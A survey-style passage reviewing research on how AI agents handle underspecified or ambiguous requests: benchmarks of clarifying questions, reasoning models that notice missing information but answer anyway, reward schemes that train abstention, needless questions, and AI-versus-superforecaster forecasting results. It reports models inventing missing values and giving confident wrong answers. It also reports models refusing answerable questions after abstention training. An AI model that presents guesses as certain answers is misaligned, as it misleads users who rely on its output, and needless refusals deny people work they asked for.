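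It is harder to say how often this would happen in ordinary use. *AM-Bench* removes the same kinds of information from every task, whereas *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people don't omit information at random and often leave out what seems obvious to them. An agent can easily guess some of these things, but others, like the rule about branches under legal review, are obvious only to people who work there. *AM-Bench* also had no human participants, so we don't know how well a competent person would do with the same incomplete requests.

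### When someone answers

In *LHAW* (February 2026), Pu and colleagues test what happens when the agent gets a reply. They take tasks from three existing benchmarks and remove one or two pieces of information from each, making 285 incomplete versions. Agents attempt these with and without a tool for asking the user questions. Another language model, given the original request, plays the user. It answers questions about the missing pieces and tells the agent to use its best judgment about anything else.

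The following scores are averages across the models tested, and count a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Source of the tasks | Full request | Information removed | Information removed, agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using software tools) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing code) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

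When agents could ask questions, they recovered more than half of the lost performance on the first set of tasks, about a fifth on the second and a third on the last. Performance fell least on the code repairs, probably because an agent can learn a lot about a bug by reading the code.

The average size of these losses depends on how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. They drew half of the MCP-Atlas set from versions that agents had failed in every trial, and used only original tasks that all of their reference models could solve. The gain from asking is more informative, particularly on those hardest versions, where Claude Opus 4.5 solved 14% without the tool and 70% with it.

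Some models hardly used the tool. On the code repairs, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of its attempts, and its score rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and its score did not improve, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Sonnet had less need to ask, since it already solved 79% of the incomplete versions without the tool. But on the versions where agents had always failed in trials, it solved 45% without the tool and 48% with it, so it still had many failures that a question might have prevented.

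On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked the user an average of 1.7 questions in attempts where it asked any, compared with about 1.1 for the other models, but its total gain was similar. A language model that graded the questions rated GPT-5.2 as asking for too much in 38% of these attempts. It also classified most of GPT-5.2's questions as combining several requests, though a busy person may prefer that.

A sentence in the instructions can change how many questions an agent asks. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer or that the user was a busy executive, to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. In 300 attempts, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the busy one 124. Its average score for partial progress, which was 39% without any help, rose by 26 points with the waiting user and by 17 with the busy one. The gain per question was larger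 with the busy user, as one would hope if the agent saves its questions for the important gaps.

*LHAW* also supports the idea that agents handle a missing detail better than a vague one. In trials on the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved 30% of the versions with a detail deleted and 19% of those where a vague phrase like "the file" replaced it. Pu and colleagues observe that vague wording often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions. This seems to contradict *AM-Bench*, where missing information did more harm than ambiguity. The results differ partly because of what each experiment removes. *AM-Bench* can remove the entire goal, while *LHAW* usually deletes only a file name or a number.

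All five models in *LHAW* date from 2025 or early 2026, and newer models may ask questions at different rates. *AM-Bench* is more recent, but its agents had no special tool for asking questions, and most of them rarely asked. Seeing such a tool may remind an agent that asking is allowed.

### Finding the hidden task

An agent can ask a good question, get a good answer and still do the task badly. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates understanding the request from carrying it out by stopping the experiment just before any work begins. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical description of acting when part of the situation, here what the user wants, is hidden.

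Each conversation has one true task, such as buying a particular toy excavator. A language model plays the user and opens with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy". The assistant can reply with a question, which the user answers briefly without volunteering more. The user's idea of what they want also starts out vague and becomes more definite as the conversation brings up relevant details. The assistant chooses when to commit to an answer, up to a limit of 15 turns, and the conversation then ends.

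After each turn, the researchers test what the assistant has understood by asking it to rank 15 candidate tasks, made up of the true task and 14 plausible alternatives. They do this in a separate thread so that the list can't influence the conversation. The assistant has recovered the task if it ranks the true one first when it commits. Picking at random would succeed 1 time in 15, or 6.7%.

The 14 models in the study recovered the task 22% of the time for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for jobs on a computer's command line. These are averages for the vaguest requests. The researchers also tried more specific openings:

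| Opening request | Shopping | Professional work | Command-line jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 22% | 28% | 32% |
| Moderate | 24% | 39% | 42% |
| Concrete | 28% | 88% | 78% |

A concrete request removes most of the difficulty in the two kinds of work. Shopping stays difficult, perhaps because the alternatives are real search results for the same kind of product and several may fit the shopper's description.

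Many of the models stopped asking too soon. They had instructions to keep asking short questions until they were confident, but GPT-5.4 committed to an answer after an average of 1.2 to 2.4 turns in all three settings. In the shopping setting, the conversation left its uncertainty over the 15 candidates about the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Gemini models took roughly four to six turns, and each model's timing was similar across tasks.

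Longer conversations alone weren't enough. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, continued for six to nine turns but still recovered only 16% of the shopping tasks. Premature commitment may also be less fixed than these results suggest. In a separate test, real people described products they had bought, and GPT-5.4 continued for about 12 turns and found the right product half the time. With simulated users describing the same products, it continued for about 10 turns. It isn't clear why it continued for so much longer in this test.

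Larger models within a family generally ranked the true task higher, but their confidence wasn't a reliably better guide to when they were wrong. On command-line jobs, the share of conversations that ended with a confident right answer rose from 11% for Qwen3.5-9B to 27% for Qwen3.5-397B, but the share that ended with a confident wrong answer also rose, from 5% to 18%.

Skill at the underlying task doesn't fully explain the differences between models either. All 14 models scored between 81% and 88% at ranking products for a fully specified search, but they differed widely in how well they found out what a vague shopper wanted. For the other two kinds of task, Dai and colleagues estimate that skill accounts for 43% to 50% of the differences between models.

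### How much better are people?

Dai and colleagues also had 50 people play the assistant in the shopping task. The participants recovered the right product 48% of the time. Their 50 conversations started from concrete requests and covered only five target products, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the models' 22% to 32%. On the same products and requests, the best model, GLM-5.1, reached 37% and the median model about 25%.

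The human lead over the best model is 11 points, with a standard error of roughly 9, so it could easily be chance. The lead over the typical model is more convincing. Results also vary widely by product. Half of the models found the right dog treats every time, while people found them in two thirds of their conversations. Almost no model ever found the right travel mug, while people found it 18% of the time.

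The study's other measure reverses the result. It rewards a high ranking for the true task, even if it isn't first, and subtracts a little for each turn:

reward = 1.5 × r − 0.02 × T

Here T is the number of turns, and r runs from 1 when the right product is ranked first to 0 when it is ranked last. Ranking it first after three turns scores 1.5 − 0.06 = 1.44. People averaged 0.64, and all 14 models did better, scoring from 0.70 to 1.10. People put the right product first more often than the models did, but ranked it much lower when they missed, perhaps because they didn't order the other 14 products carefully. The models therefore did better only if a near miss counts for something, which it usually doesn't for someone about to place an order.

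The best evidence of a human advantage comes from giving models the transcripts of people's conversations. After reading them, the median model guessed the product correctly 49.5% of the time, about twice as often as after its own conversations. The models could evidently draw the right conclusion from good answers but were worse at getting those answers from the user.

This skill seems trainable, and the researchers tried training it in Qwen3.5-9B on the shopping task. Imitating 500 good conversations raised the model's recovery rate on vague requests from 15% to 20%. Another version, trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for ranking the true task highly when it committed, reached 24%. The second method also cut confident wrong answers from 53% of conversations to 19%, mostly because the model was more often suitably unsure when it was wrong. On the products that people had tried,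 this version recovered 27.5%, so training closed only a small part of the gap.

All of these results are seriously limited because the researchers switched off the models' reasoning or set it to the lowest available level. Reasoning might help a model choose a question that divides 15 possibilities well, so the early commitment could be partly a result of this setting. The models are also older than the current ones. The scores depend on the simulated user as well, since all three assistants that Dai and colleagues tested scored higher when it was given its full wishes from the start. The study shows that a model can be good at a task and poor at finding out which task the user wants, but it gives little idea of how GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would do with reasoning turned on.

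### Requests that change along the way

People often explain what they want a bit at a time, and sometimes change their minds. Laban and colleagues found earlier that models perform worse when a complete request is split across several turns. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) extends this work to users who correct themselves or switch to a different task.

One test starts with a problem that has a checkable answer and builds a conversation backwards from it. The user might reveal a detail late ("I am vegan"), revise one (from New York to Brooklyn) or switch tasks (from finding a restaurant to booking it). The last turn always brings the conversation to the original problem, so the original answer key still works. By then the model has seen everything it needs, so any drop in the score must come from the way the information arrived.

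The full version has two changes of each kind, spread over seven turns. GPT-5.5's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. The other eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6, fell by 16 to 22 points on the same problems. Tack and colleagues also tested the changes separately, with these results for GPT-5.5:

| Conversation | Mathematics | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
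|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem at once | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Details revealed late | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Details revised | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Task switched | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All three | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

Revealing or revising details did little harm in mathematics. Switching tasks did far more harm in both mathematics and database queries. In web research, by contrast, revealing details late did the most harm, perhaps because the model had already spent its effort searching for the wrong thing. The samples outside mathematics are small. The software repair sample has only 50 problems, so the apparent improvement after a revision amounts to two of them.

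Some of the worst scores in the study have little to do with understanding the user. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 all scored 0% on software repair in the full version. Tack and colleagues found that agents such as GPT-5.1 used up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on searching through the code. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 had a limit of 200 because they ran out more readily, so the software scores aren't directly comparable across all the models.

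The losses in mathematics need a different explanation. Part of it is that models lose track of the current request. After each turn, the researchers asked GPT-5.1 to state what the user now wanted. It was right 98% of the time when the user had added two late details, but 82% when the user had changed the task twice. A person might make the same mistake, because the user doesn't repeat the details that carry over from the old task to the new one.

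Giving GPT-5.5 a correct summary of the user's current wishes at every turn raised its accuracy on database queries with a change of task from 65% to 75%. It reached 80% when it saw the whole problem at once, so the earlier conversation seems to interfere even when the model has the correct request.

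## Do models notice ambiguity, and why do they answer anyway?

An agent that deletes the wrong branch may not have realised that "the old branch" could mean several, or it may have realised this and picked one anyway. Most of the experiments so far can't distinguish the two, because they count the questions an agent asks, and it asks none in either case. To fix the first problem, the model has to get better at reading requests, but the second may only require giving it a reason to ask.

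### The same questions under two instructions

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested whether models notice ambiguity separately from whether they act on it, by giving ten models the same questions with different instructions. They drew 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a set of general-knowledge questions labelled by whether they have more than one valid reading. Of these, 425 had a single reading and 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

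When the prompt explained what ambiguity is and asked whether a question had any, eight of the ten models flagged between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the prompt asked for an answer, seven models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and the other three answered 86% to 93%. No model asked for clarification more than 5% of the time. Six of the models show the range:

| Model | Ambiguous questions it flagged | Clear questions it flagged | Ambiguous questions where it asked for clarification |
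|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% |

Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't mention it in their answers. However, the figures for clear questions suggest that much of the flagging is just agreement with the prompt. Qwen2.5-14B flagged 70% of the ambiguous questions and 68% of the clear ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Averaged over all ten models, the rates were 62% and 49%. Asking whether a question is ambiguous invites the answer yes, and almost any question looks ambiguous if you search for a second reading. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet, whose two rates differ by about 24 points, do seem to have recognised some ambiguity that their answers left out, but much less than the headline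 figure suggests.

The low rate of asking is also a little misleading. The models were told to answer, and a reply that names the lead actress in each version of *Annie* would count as an answer even though it handles the ambiguity well. The models are from GPT-4.1's generation or earlier, so the study doesn't show how current ones behave.

### Doubt in the reasoning, certainty in the answer

With a reasoning model, researchers can look for signs of noticing in the intermediate steps. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, define three rates for questions that lack a necessary fact. The *detection rate* is the share of responses whose reasoning recognises that something is missing. The *abstention rate* is the share whose final answer declines to commit. *Abstention given detection* is the share of the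 responses with a detected gap that go on to abstain. If a model never abstains without having noticed the gap, then

abstention rate = detection rate × abstention given detection

Five annotators read 200 abstaining responses and found that all of them had identified what was missing, so the equation is a good approximation.

Gu and colleagues applied these measures to two open-weight reasoning models. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking detected the gap in 52.9% of its responses and abstained in 21.1%, so it acted on 40% of its detections. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected the gap in 45.3% of its responses and abstained in 18.6%, so it acted on 41%.

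The paper focuses on models that noticed the gap but answered anyway, but missing the gap was more common. Qwen missed it in 47% of responses, and noticed it but answered anyway in 32%. For DeepSeek, the figures were 55% and 27%. Even if Qwen had never answered after noticing the gap, it would still have been wrong on almost half of these questions.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues found the same pattern a year earlier in *AbstentionBench* (2025). Their benchmark combines 20 datasets and includes over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively, such as what dose to give a dog when the prescription is per kilogram and the owner hasn't given its weight. Reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can internally tell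 whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

Doubt in the reasoning doesn't always show that a model has noticed an ambiguity, though, because some models also express doubt about answerable questions. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted such doubt as abstention, they also got more false alarms on answerable questions, especially with s1, a model optimised to interrupt itself with "Wait".

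Models can be better at recognizing that information is missing than at identifying what is missing. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang and colleagues gave models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, logic problems and asked how many values they would need before they could answer. The models answered "none" for only 0.6% of the incomplete problems. But when two values were missing, they got the number right less than half the time, and guessed too low over four times as often as too high. They had even more trouble identifying the values. No model chose exactly the right set more than 40% of the time when two were missing, or 20% when three were, and telling the models how many to choose helped only modestly.

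Whether a model recognised in its reasoning that one of these problems was incomplete had almost no bearing on whether it eventually obtained the information it needed. Mentioning the particular missing values in its first turn did predict success. An agent could likewise recognise that "clean up" is vague and still not ask which branches the lawyers are reviewing.

People seem to be better than models at spotting unanswerable questions. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) asked people to sort 24 mathematics and common-sense questions into answerable and not definitively answerable. The 83 participants who passed an attention check recognised unanswerable questions well above chance, and took about as long over them as over answerable ones. Every reasoning model in the study abstained less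 reliably than the participants did. The comparison favours people, however, because they had seen examples of both kinds of question and had a button for each. The models wrote free-form replies, although their prompt did warn that information might be missing.

### Newer models with tools and data

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests eleven models from 2026 on DiscoBench, a set of 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that take several web searches to answer. Each question contains one to three ambiguous steps. The researchers created most of these by replacing a detail that identifies one thing, such as a film, with a description that fits several. If the agent asks for clarification, a simulated user gives it a clue that resolves the ambiguity.

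The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of the questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 39.8%. Five models also attempted the questions with the ambiguity removed and scored 27 to 40 points higher.

Agents that searched and then asked the user got past an ambiguous step 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed directly and 51.9% for those that searched heavily before guessing. Tao and colleagues infer that the heavy searchers had usually seen several candidates and were uncertain, but didn't ask the user. That is plausible, but agents may also search longest at the hardest steps, which would also lower their success rate. The benchmark can't distinguish these explanations because it counts an ambiguity as detected only if the agent asks about it.

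Warning models in the prompt that questions might be ambiguous raised their detection score from 45.3% to 64.9%, averaged over ten models. This score penalises both missed ambiguities and needless questions. So in at least some of the cases where models said nothing, they could have recognised the ambiguity but didn't look for it or didn't think they should mention it. Accuracy on the whole questions rose less, from 28.6% to 33.7%.

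In the most recent study, *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) gave models questions about Indian mutual funds along with a record from a lookup tool. One question asked for the net inflow into a category of funds, which is the money invested minus the money withdrawn. The record contained a figure labelled only "growth", which was the month's change in total assets and therefore included market movements. GPT-4.1 reported this figure as the net inflow, overstating the true value by a factor of 2.9. A check that compared the answer with the record would have passed it, because the number was in the record.

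With records like this, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B gave wrong answers in 96 of 126 cases. When the tool returned all the candidate figures with clear labels, they were wrong in 7 of 126. In the full set of 162 answers from unclear records, only one included a question to the user.

Yadav and colleagues repeated the test on five more models. Gemini 3.8 Flash and three small open-weight models did no better, each giving 99 to 113 wrong answers out of 126. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 38 wrong answers and mostly pointed out the problem or asked for clarification. In a separate test, eleven current models answered questions about a user's investment in a fund. Either they had figures for two versions of the fund but weren't told which one the user held, or they weren't told whether the user had invested all at once or monthly. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 always mentioned that there were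 two possibilities. Of the 149 answers that picked one without saying so, 140 came from five other models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7.

These counts include only answers that two AI coders read the same way, and the coders were GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 themselves. The researchers also designed the questions to expose this error, so the rates don't predict how often it happens in practice. Still, the contrast between models is too large to dismiss. In late 2026, many models commonly answer without mentioning the ambiguity, but some of the strongest have largely stopped doing so, at least on questions like these.

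### Why answer anyway?

Su and Cardie argue that the rewards used in training teach models to answer even when they could point out an ambiguity, because people rate direct, useful-looking answers highly. This resembles Kalai and colleagues' argument that ordinary accuracy scores encourage guessing. Su and Cardie don't test their explanation, but other studies come closer to doing so.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared copies of Tülu 3 released from successive stages of its training. Training on example answers and then on preferences between answers improved abstention on most kinds of question, but not on those where the context lacked a key detail. The last stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, made abstention worse. They also found that abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary models they were built from. Tsvilodub and colleagues made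 the same comparison in six model families. The reasoning versions were better at answering than at abstaining, while the opposite was generally true of the ordinary versions.

These comparisons suggest that reasoning training contributes to the habit of answering anyway, though not necessarily through its rewards. Both of the reasoning models in *AbstentionBench* learned by imitating the written reasoning of other models, so they may have picked up the habit without being rewarded for it. Gu and colleagues tested the effect of rewards more directly. When they trained their two models with a reward for abstaining on incomplete questions, abstention rose from 21.1% to 63.6% in Qwen and from 18.6% to 52.7% in DeepSeek. Rewards can therefore substantially reduce the habit, which makes it more likely that they helped create it.

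Guessing is also right surprisingly often. Direct guesses got past more than half of the ambiguous steps in DiscoBench, and Huang and colleagues report that a fairly small model gets 60% to 70% of cases right on a medical benchmark from the incomplete initial description alone. Training that checks only the final answer would reinforce those lucky guesses.

Models may instead treat relevant text as a sign that a question is answerable. Su and Cardie repeated their tests with Wikipedia passages attached to each question. The passages raised average accuracy on the ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but most models asked for clarification even less often. Claude Haiku, which had asked the most, went from 4.9% to 2.4%. When the models judged whether questions were clear, the passages made eight of the ten more likely to call a clear question clear, and six less likely to flag an ambiguous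 one. Passages about *Annie* don't contain information about which version the user had in mind, so they shouldn't have made models less likely to flag the ambiguity. But the other four models flagged more ambiguous questions with the passages than without.

Yadav and colleagues found something similar with three small models when they renamed the fields in the unclear records to state what each figure measured. Mislabelled answers fell from 42 to 10 out of 54 when the record was about the wrong company, fund or method, but only from 59 to 57 out of 72 when it held a figure closely related to the one requested, such as the change in assets instead of the net inflow. On DiscoBench, too, agents often caught false statements in a question more easily than descriptions that fit several things. Models seem to react when the evidence conflicts with the question, and ambiguity usually produces no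 conflict, since a page about the wrong *Annie* can still be accurate.

The third possible explanation is long reasoning, in which a model identifies a gap but continues to an answer anyway. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, then carried on. Some assumed a typical value for the missing number, such as how many students a campus usually has, and calculated with that. Kirichenko and colleagues varied s1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more reasoning, s1 answered complete questions better, but it abstained about as often on one set of mathematics problems and less often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

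Reasoning length alone is probably not the cause, though. GPT-4.1 and the other models in Su and Cardie's study weren't trained for long reasoning, and they still almost never asked. On DiscoBench, higher reasoning effort improved performance. When Tsvilodub and colleagues trained models with a reward for correct answers and correct abstentions, abstention improved even though average reasoning on unanswerable questions shrank only from 1,261 to 1,170 tokens. It seems more likely that when a model is already inclined to answer, long reasoning gives it more room to invent the information it lacks.

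The reward explanation has the strongest evidence of the three, because when researchers changed the reward, the models' behaviour changed too. But all three explanations could be true, and nobody has yet varied all three factors in one experiment.

A simpler failure is when a model can state a fact but doesn't apply it. Yadav and colleagues asked how much an investor living outside India would receive from selling a fund. When asked directly, GPT-4.1 correctly stated that 30% of such an investor's gain is withheld as tax. When working as an agent, it quoted the pre-tax amount in all ten runs and applied the tax only when the question explicitly asked for the after-tax amount.

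### Training models to stop

Gu and colleagues propose a method called Judge-Then-Solve, which makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before it tries to answer. The model lists what it knows, checks whether this determines the answer, and writes a verdict. If the verdict is "unanswerable", it has to stop reasoning and explain what is missing. The researchers teach this format with 1,091 examples and then use reinforcement learning. The main part of the reward works as follows:

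| | Model abstains | Model answers correctly | Model answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information missing | +1 | n/a | 0 |
| Information complete | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Suppose the model thinks that information is missing with probability p, and that it would answer correctly with probability q if nothing were missing. Abstaining then earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, and answering earns (1 − p)q. Abstaining is better when

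p > (1 + q) / (2 + q)

For q = 0.9, the threshold is about 0.66, so a model trained this way should abstain once it is about two-thirds sure that something is missing.

The remaining parts of the reward check that the response follows the format and agrees with its own verdict, and slightly favour shorter reasoning when the model fails to abstain. The results were:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | DeepSeek before | DeepSeek after |
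|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 52.9% | 72.9% | 45.3% | 88.7% |
| Abstention rate | 21.1% | 72.4% | 18.6% | 88.5% |
| Abstention given detection | 40.0% | 99.3% | 41.1% | 99.8% |
| Complete questions answered correctly | 97.5% | 93.4% | 91.8% | 86.8% |

After training, the models almost always acted on a gap they had noticed. This is partly because the format allows no further reasoning after a verdict of "unanswerable". Qwen still missed the gap in 27% of responses, and these now account for nearly all of its failures. Both models also lost four or five points of accuracy on complete questions, mainly because they refused some they could have answered.

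Simply instructing Qwen to check first whether it had all the necessary information worked almost as well as training. Its abstention rate rose to 65.8%, and it answered 94.0% of complete questions correctly. DeepSeek gained much more from training than from the same instruction, which brought its abstention rate to only 52.7%. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a prompt describing when to abstain helped, although they doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

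Tsvilodub and colleagues instead penalise the reasoning that follows the discovery of a gap:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × a − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here a is 1 if the model correctly answers or abstains and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in its reasoning, and k is the first sentence that mentions missing information. A model that first mentions the gap in sentence 10, continues to sentence 40 and then correctly abstains scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.625. If it had stopped at sentence 10, it would have scored 1. A model could also raise its score by mentioning the gap later instead of stopping sooner, but the smaller models in the study still mentioned it at about the same point and stopped sooner.

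Abstention rose by an average of 14.7% according to the paper's abstract, and 17.5 points according to its results. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, compared with 9 points under a reward that penalised all long reasoning. It fell by 2 points under a reward for correct answers and abstentions alone, so the main advantage of the more elaborate reward over this one is shorter reasoning. All four models in this experiment were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). We don't know from either study how much the largest models would gain or lose.

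### Asking about everything

Models can also ask for clarification too often. Yadav and colleagues tried a prompt that makes a model state what the question asks for and what each figure measures before it answers. On the unclear records, the prompt cut one small open-weight model's wrong answers from 38 to 9 out of 53, mostly because the model asked the user a question 33 times instead of once. Its plainly correct answers also fell from 11 to none. When the records were clearly labelled and it had no need to ask, the model still did so in 21 of 53 cases.

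Whether this is an improvement depends on how annoying a needless question is. The researchers calculate that the prompt is the best policy only if a needless question is between half as bad and about as bad as a wrong answer. If needless questions are less bad than that, the model might as well always ask, and if they are worse, it performs better without the prompt.

Asking more questions doesn't guarantee better results either. On DiscoBench, the warning about ambiguity raised Claude Opus 4.7's questions from 0.58 to 1.05 per task, but its accuracy fell slightly, from 39.8% to 38.9%. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task without the warning, but about 95% of them were good, so a model that knows what to ask evidently doesn't always know when to ask.

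*Correct-Detect* (2025) describes a related trade-off with pronouns. In most sentences, a model should work out who a pronoun refers to, but in "Anna told Maria that she had won", it should recognise that "she" could be either woman. Models could do well at either task, but struggled to do both at once.

The strongest models may be avoiding this trade-off. In the mutual-fund tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 answered every fully specified question correctly and pointed out when a question left a choice open. But those tests covered a narrow set of questions with neatly labelled data. When the labels were unclear, GPT-6.1 Sol gave 38 wrong answers.

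## How well do models weigh uncertain evidence?

A clarifying question doesn't help when nobody knows the answer, as with the 3 a.m. login from an unfamiliar country. The best an agent can do then is give a probability. The best AI systems now forecast future events about as accurately as the best people. Models have done worse at judging their own answers and, at least in 2025, at judging how much a new fact should change a diagnosis.

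### Grading a probability

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it rates 20% likely happen 20% of the time. That takes many forecasts to check, whereas the *Brier score* grades each one separately:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An analyst who gives a 90% chance to an attack that never comes scores 0.9² = 0.81, while a forecast of 60% would have scored 0.36. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

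Exaggerating doesn't pay under this rule. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecast of p scores on average

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is lowest when p equals q. The second term comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove, and it varies from question to question. Brier scores are therefore comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

Bayes' rule shows what probability the evidence supports:

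P(attack, given an alert) = P(alert, given an attack) × P(attack) / P(alert)

Suppose 1% of the events on a network are attacks, and a detector catches 95% of them but also raises an alert on 5% of harmless events. Out of 10,000 events, 100 are attacks, which produce 95 alerts. The other 9,900 produce 495 false alerts. So only 95 of the 590 alerts, or about 16%, come from attacks. The share is this low because attacks are rare, which an answer of 95% would ignore.

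The rule also applies to further evidence. An alert is 19 times as likely from an attack as from a harmless event, so it multiplies the odds of an attack by 19, from 1:99 to 19:99. A second, independent clue that is four times as likely in an attack as in a harmless event would raise the odds to 76:99, or a probability of about 43%. A clue that is equally likely either way should leave the odds unchanged. An estimate can be wrong because of an incorrect base rate or the wrong weight on a clue, and the final number alone doesn't show which.

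### Forecasts of real events

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests how well models estimate the probabilities of events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't have been in their training data. According to Epoch AI, its questions are either "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices, or "market" questions, which come from sites where people bet on or forecast events. The human baseline is the median forecast of *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

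Around autumn 2025, the best model, GPT-4.5, still trailed superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 to their 0.081 (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The institute projected that models would catch up in late 2026, with a wide margin of error. In about April 2026, models still trailed on market questions, with a score of 0.059 to the superforecasters' 0.039, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026). Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result.

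By July the gap had nearly disappeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that a system from Cassi AI was the first AI system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. Superforecasters' overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of Cassi's system (p = 0.41) or of entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14 to 0.16).

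The comparison's main weakness is that the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, and the institute extrapolates from those predictions to questions the forecasters never saw. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a "frozen human baseline". The institute acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

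A second comparison avoids this problem because people and AI systems forecast the same questions in the same season. Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs tournaments between bots and professional forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions. The scores below compare a team of ten leading bots with a team of ten professionals. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The intervals are from Metaculus, and the summer result is from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

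| Season | Bot team's score per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no significant difference (p = 0.94) |

The intervals for spring 2025 and spring 2026 don't come close to overlapping, so the improvement is very unlikely to be chance. The best individual professionals may still outperform the bots. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals ranked above every individual bot, although professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The choice of bots also matters a lot, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

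In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but results from a public contest also support his view. On 20 August, a bot was in first place in the summer Metaculus Cup, and AI systems held five of the top ten places.

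These results come from whole systems. Cassi's system splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. Asking a chatbot for a probability involves much less than this.

Forecasters on ForecastBench's market questions also receive the current market price, which already combines many people's judgments. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked how many forecasters beat that price. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of those with enough resolved questions had done worse than the price. None was reliably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Parity between these two on market questions therefore means that both are about as good as a price they could have copied. That is still a high standard,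 but analysts assessing security alerts and intelligence officers forecasting wars have no price to start from.

### Confidence in an answer

A model can forecast well on average and still be bad at estimating whether its own answers are right. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) argue that calibration, the usual test of these estimates, misses too much. A program that rates every event on a network 1% likely to be an attack is perfectly calibrated if 1% of them are, but its ratings don't help an analyst choose which events to look at. A program can also be calibrated across a benchmark but overconfident on one topic and underconfident on another.

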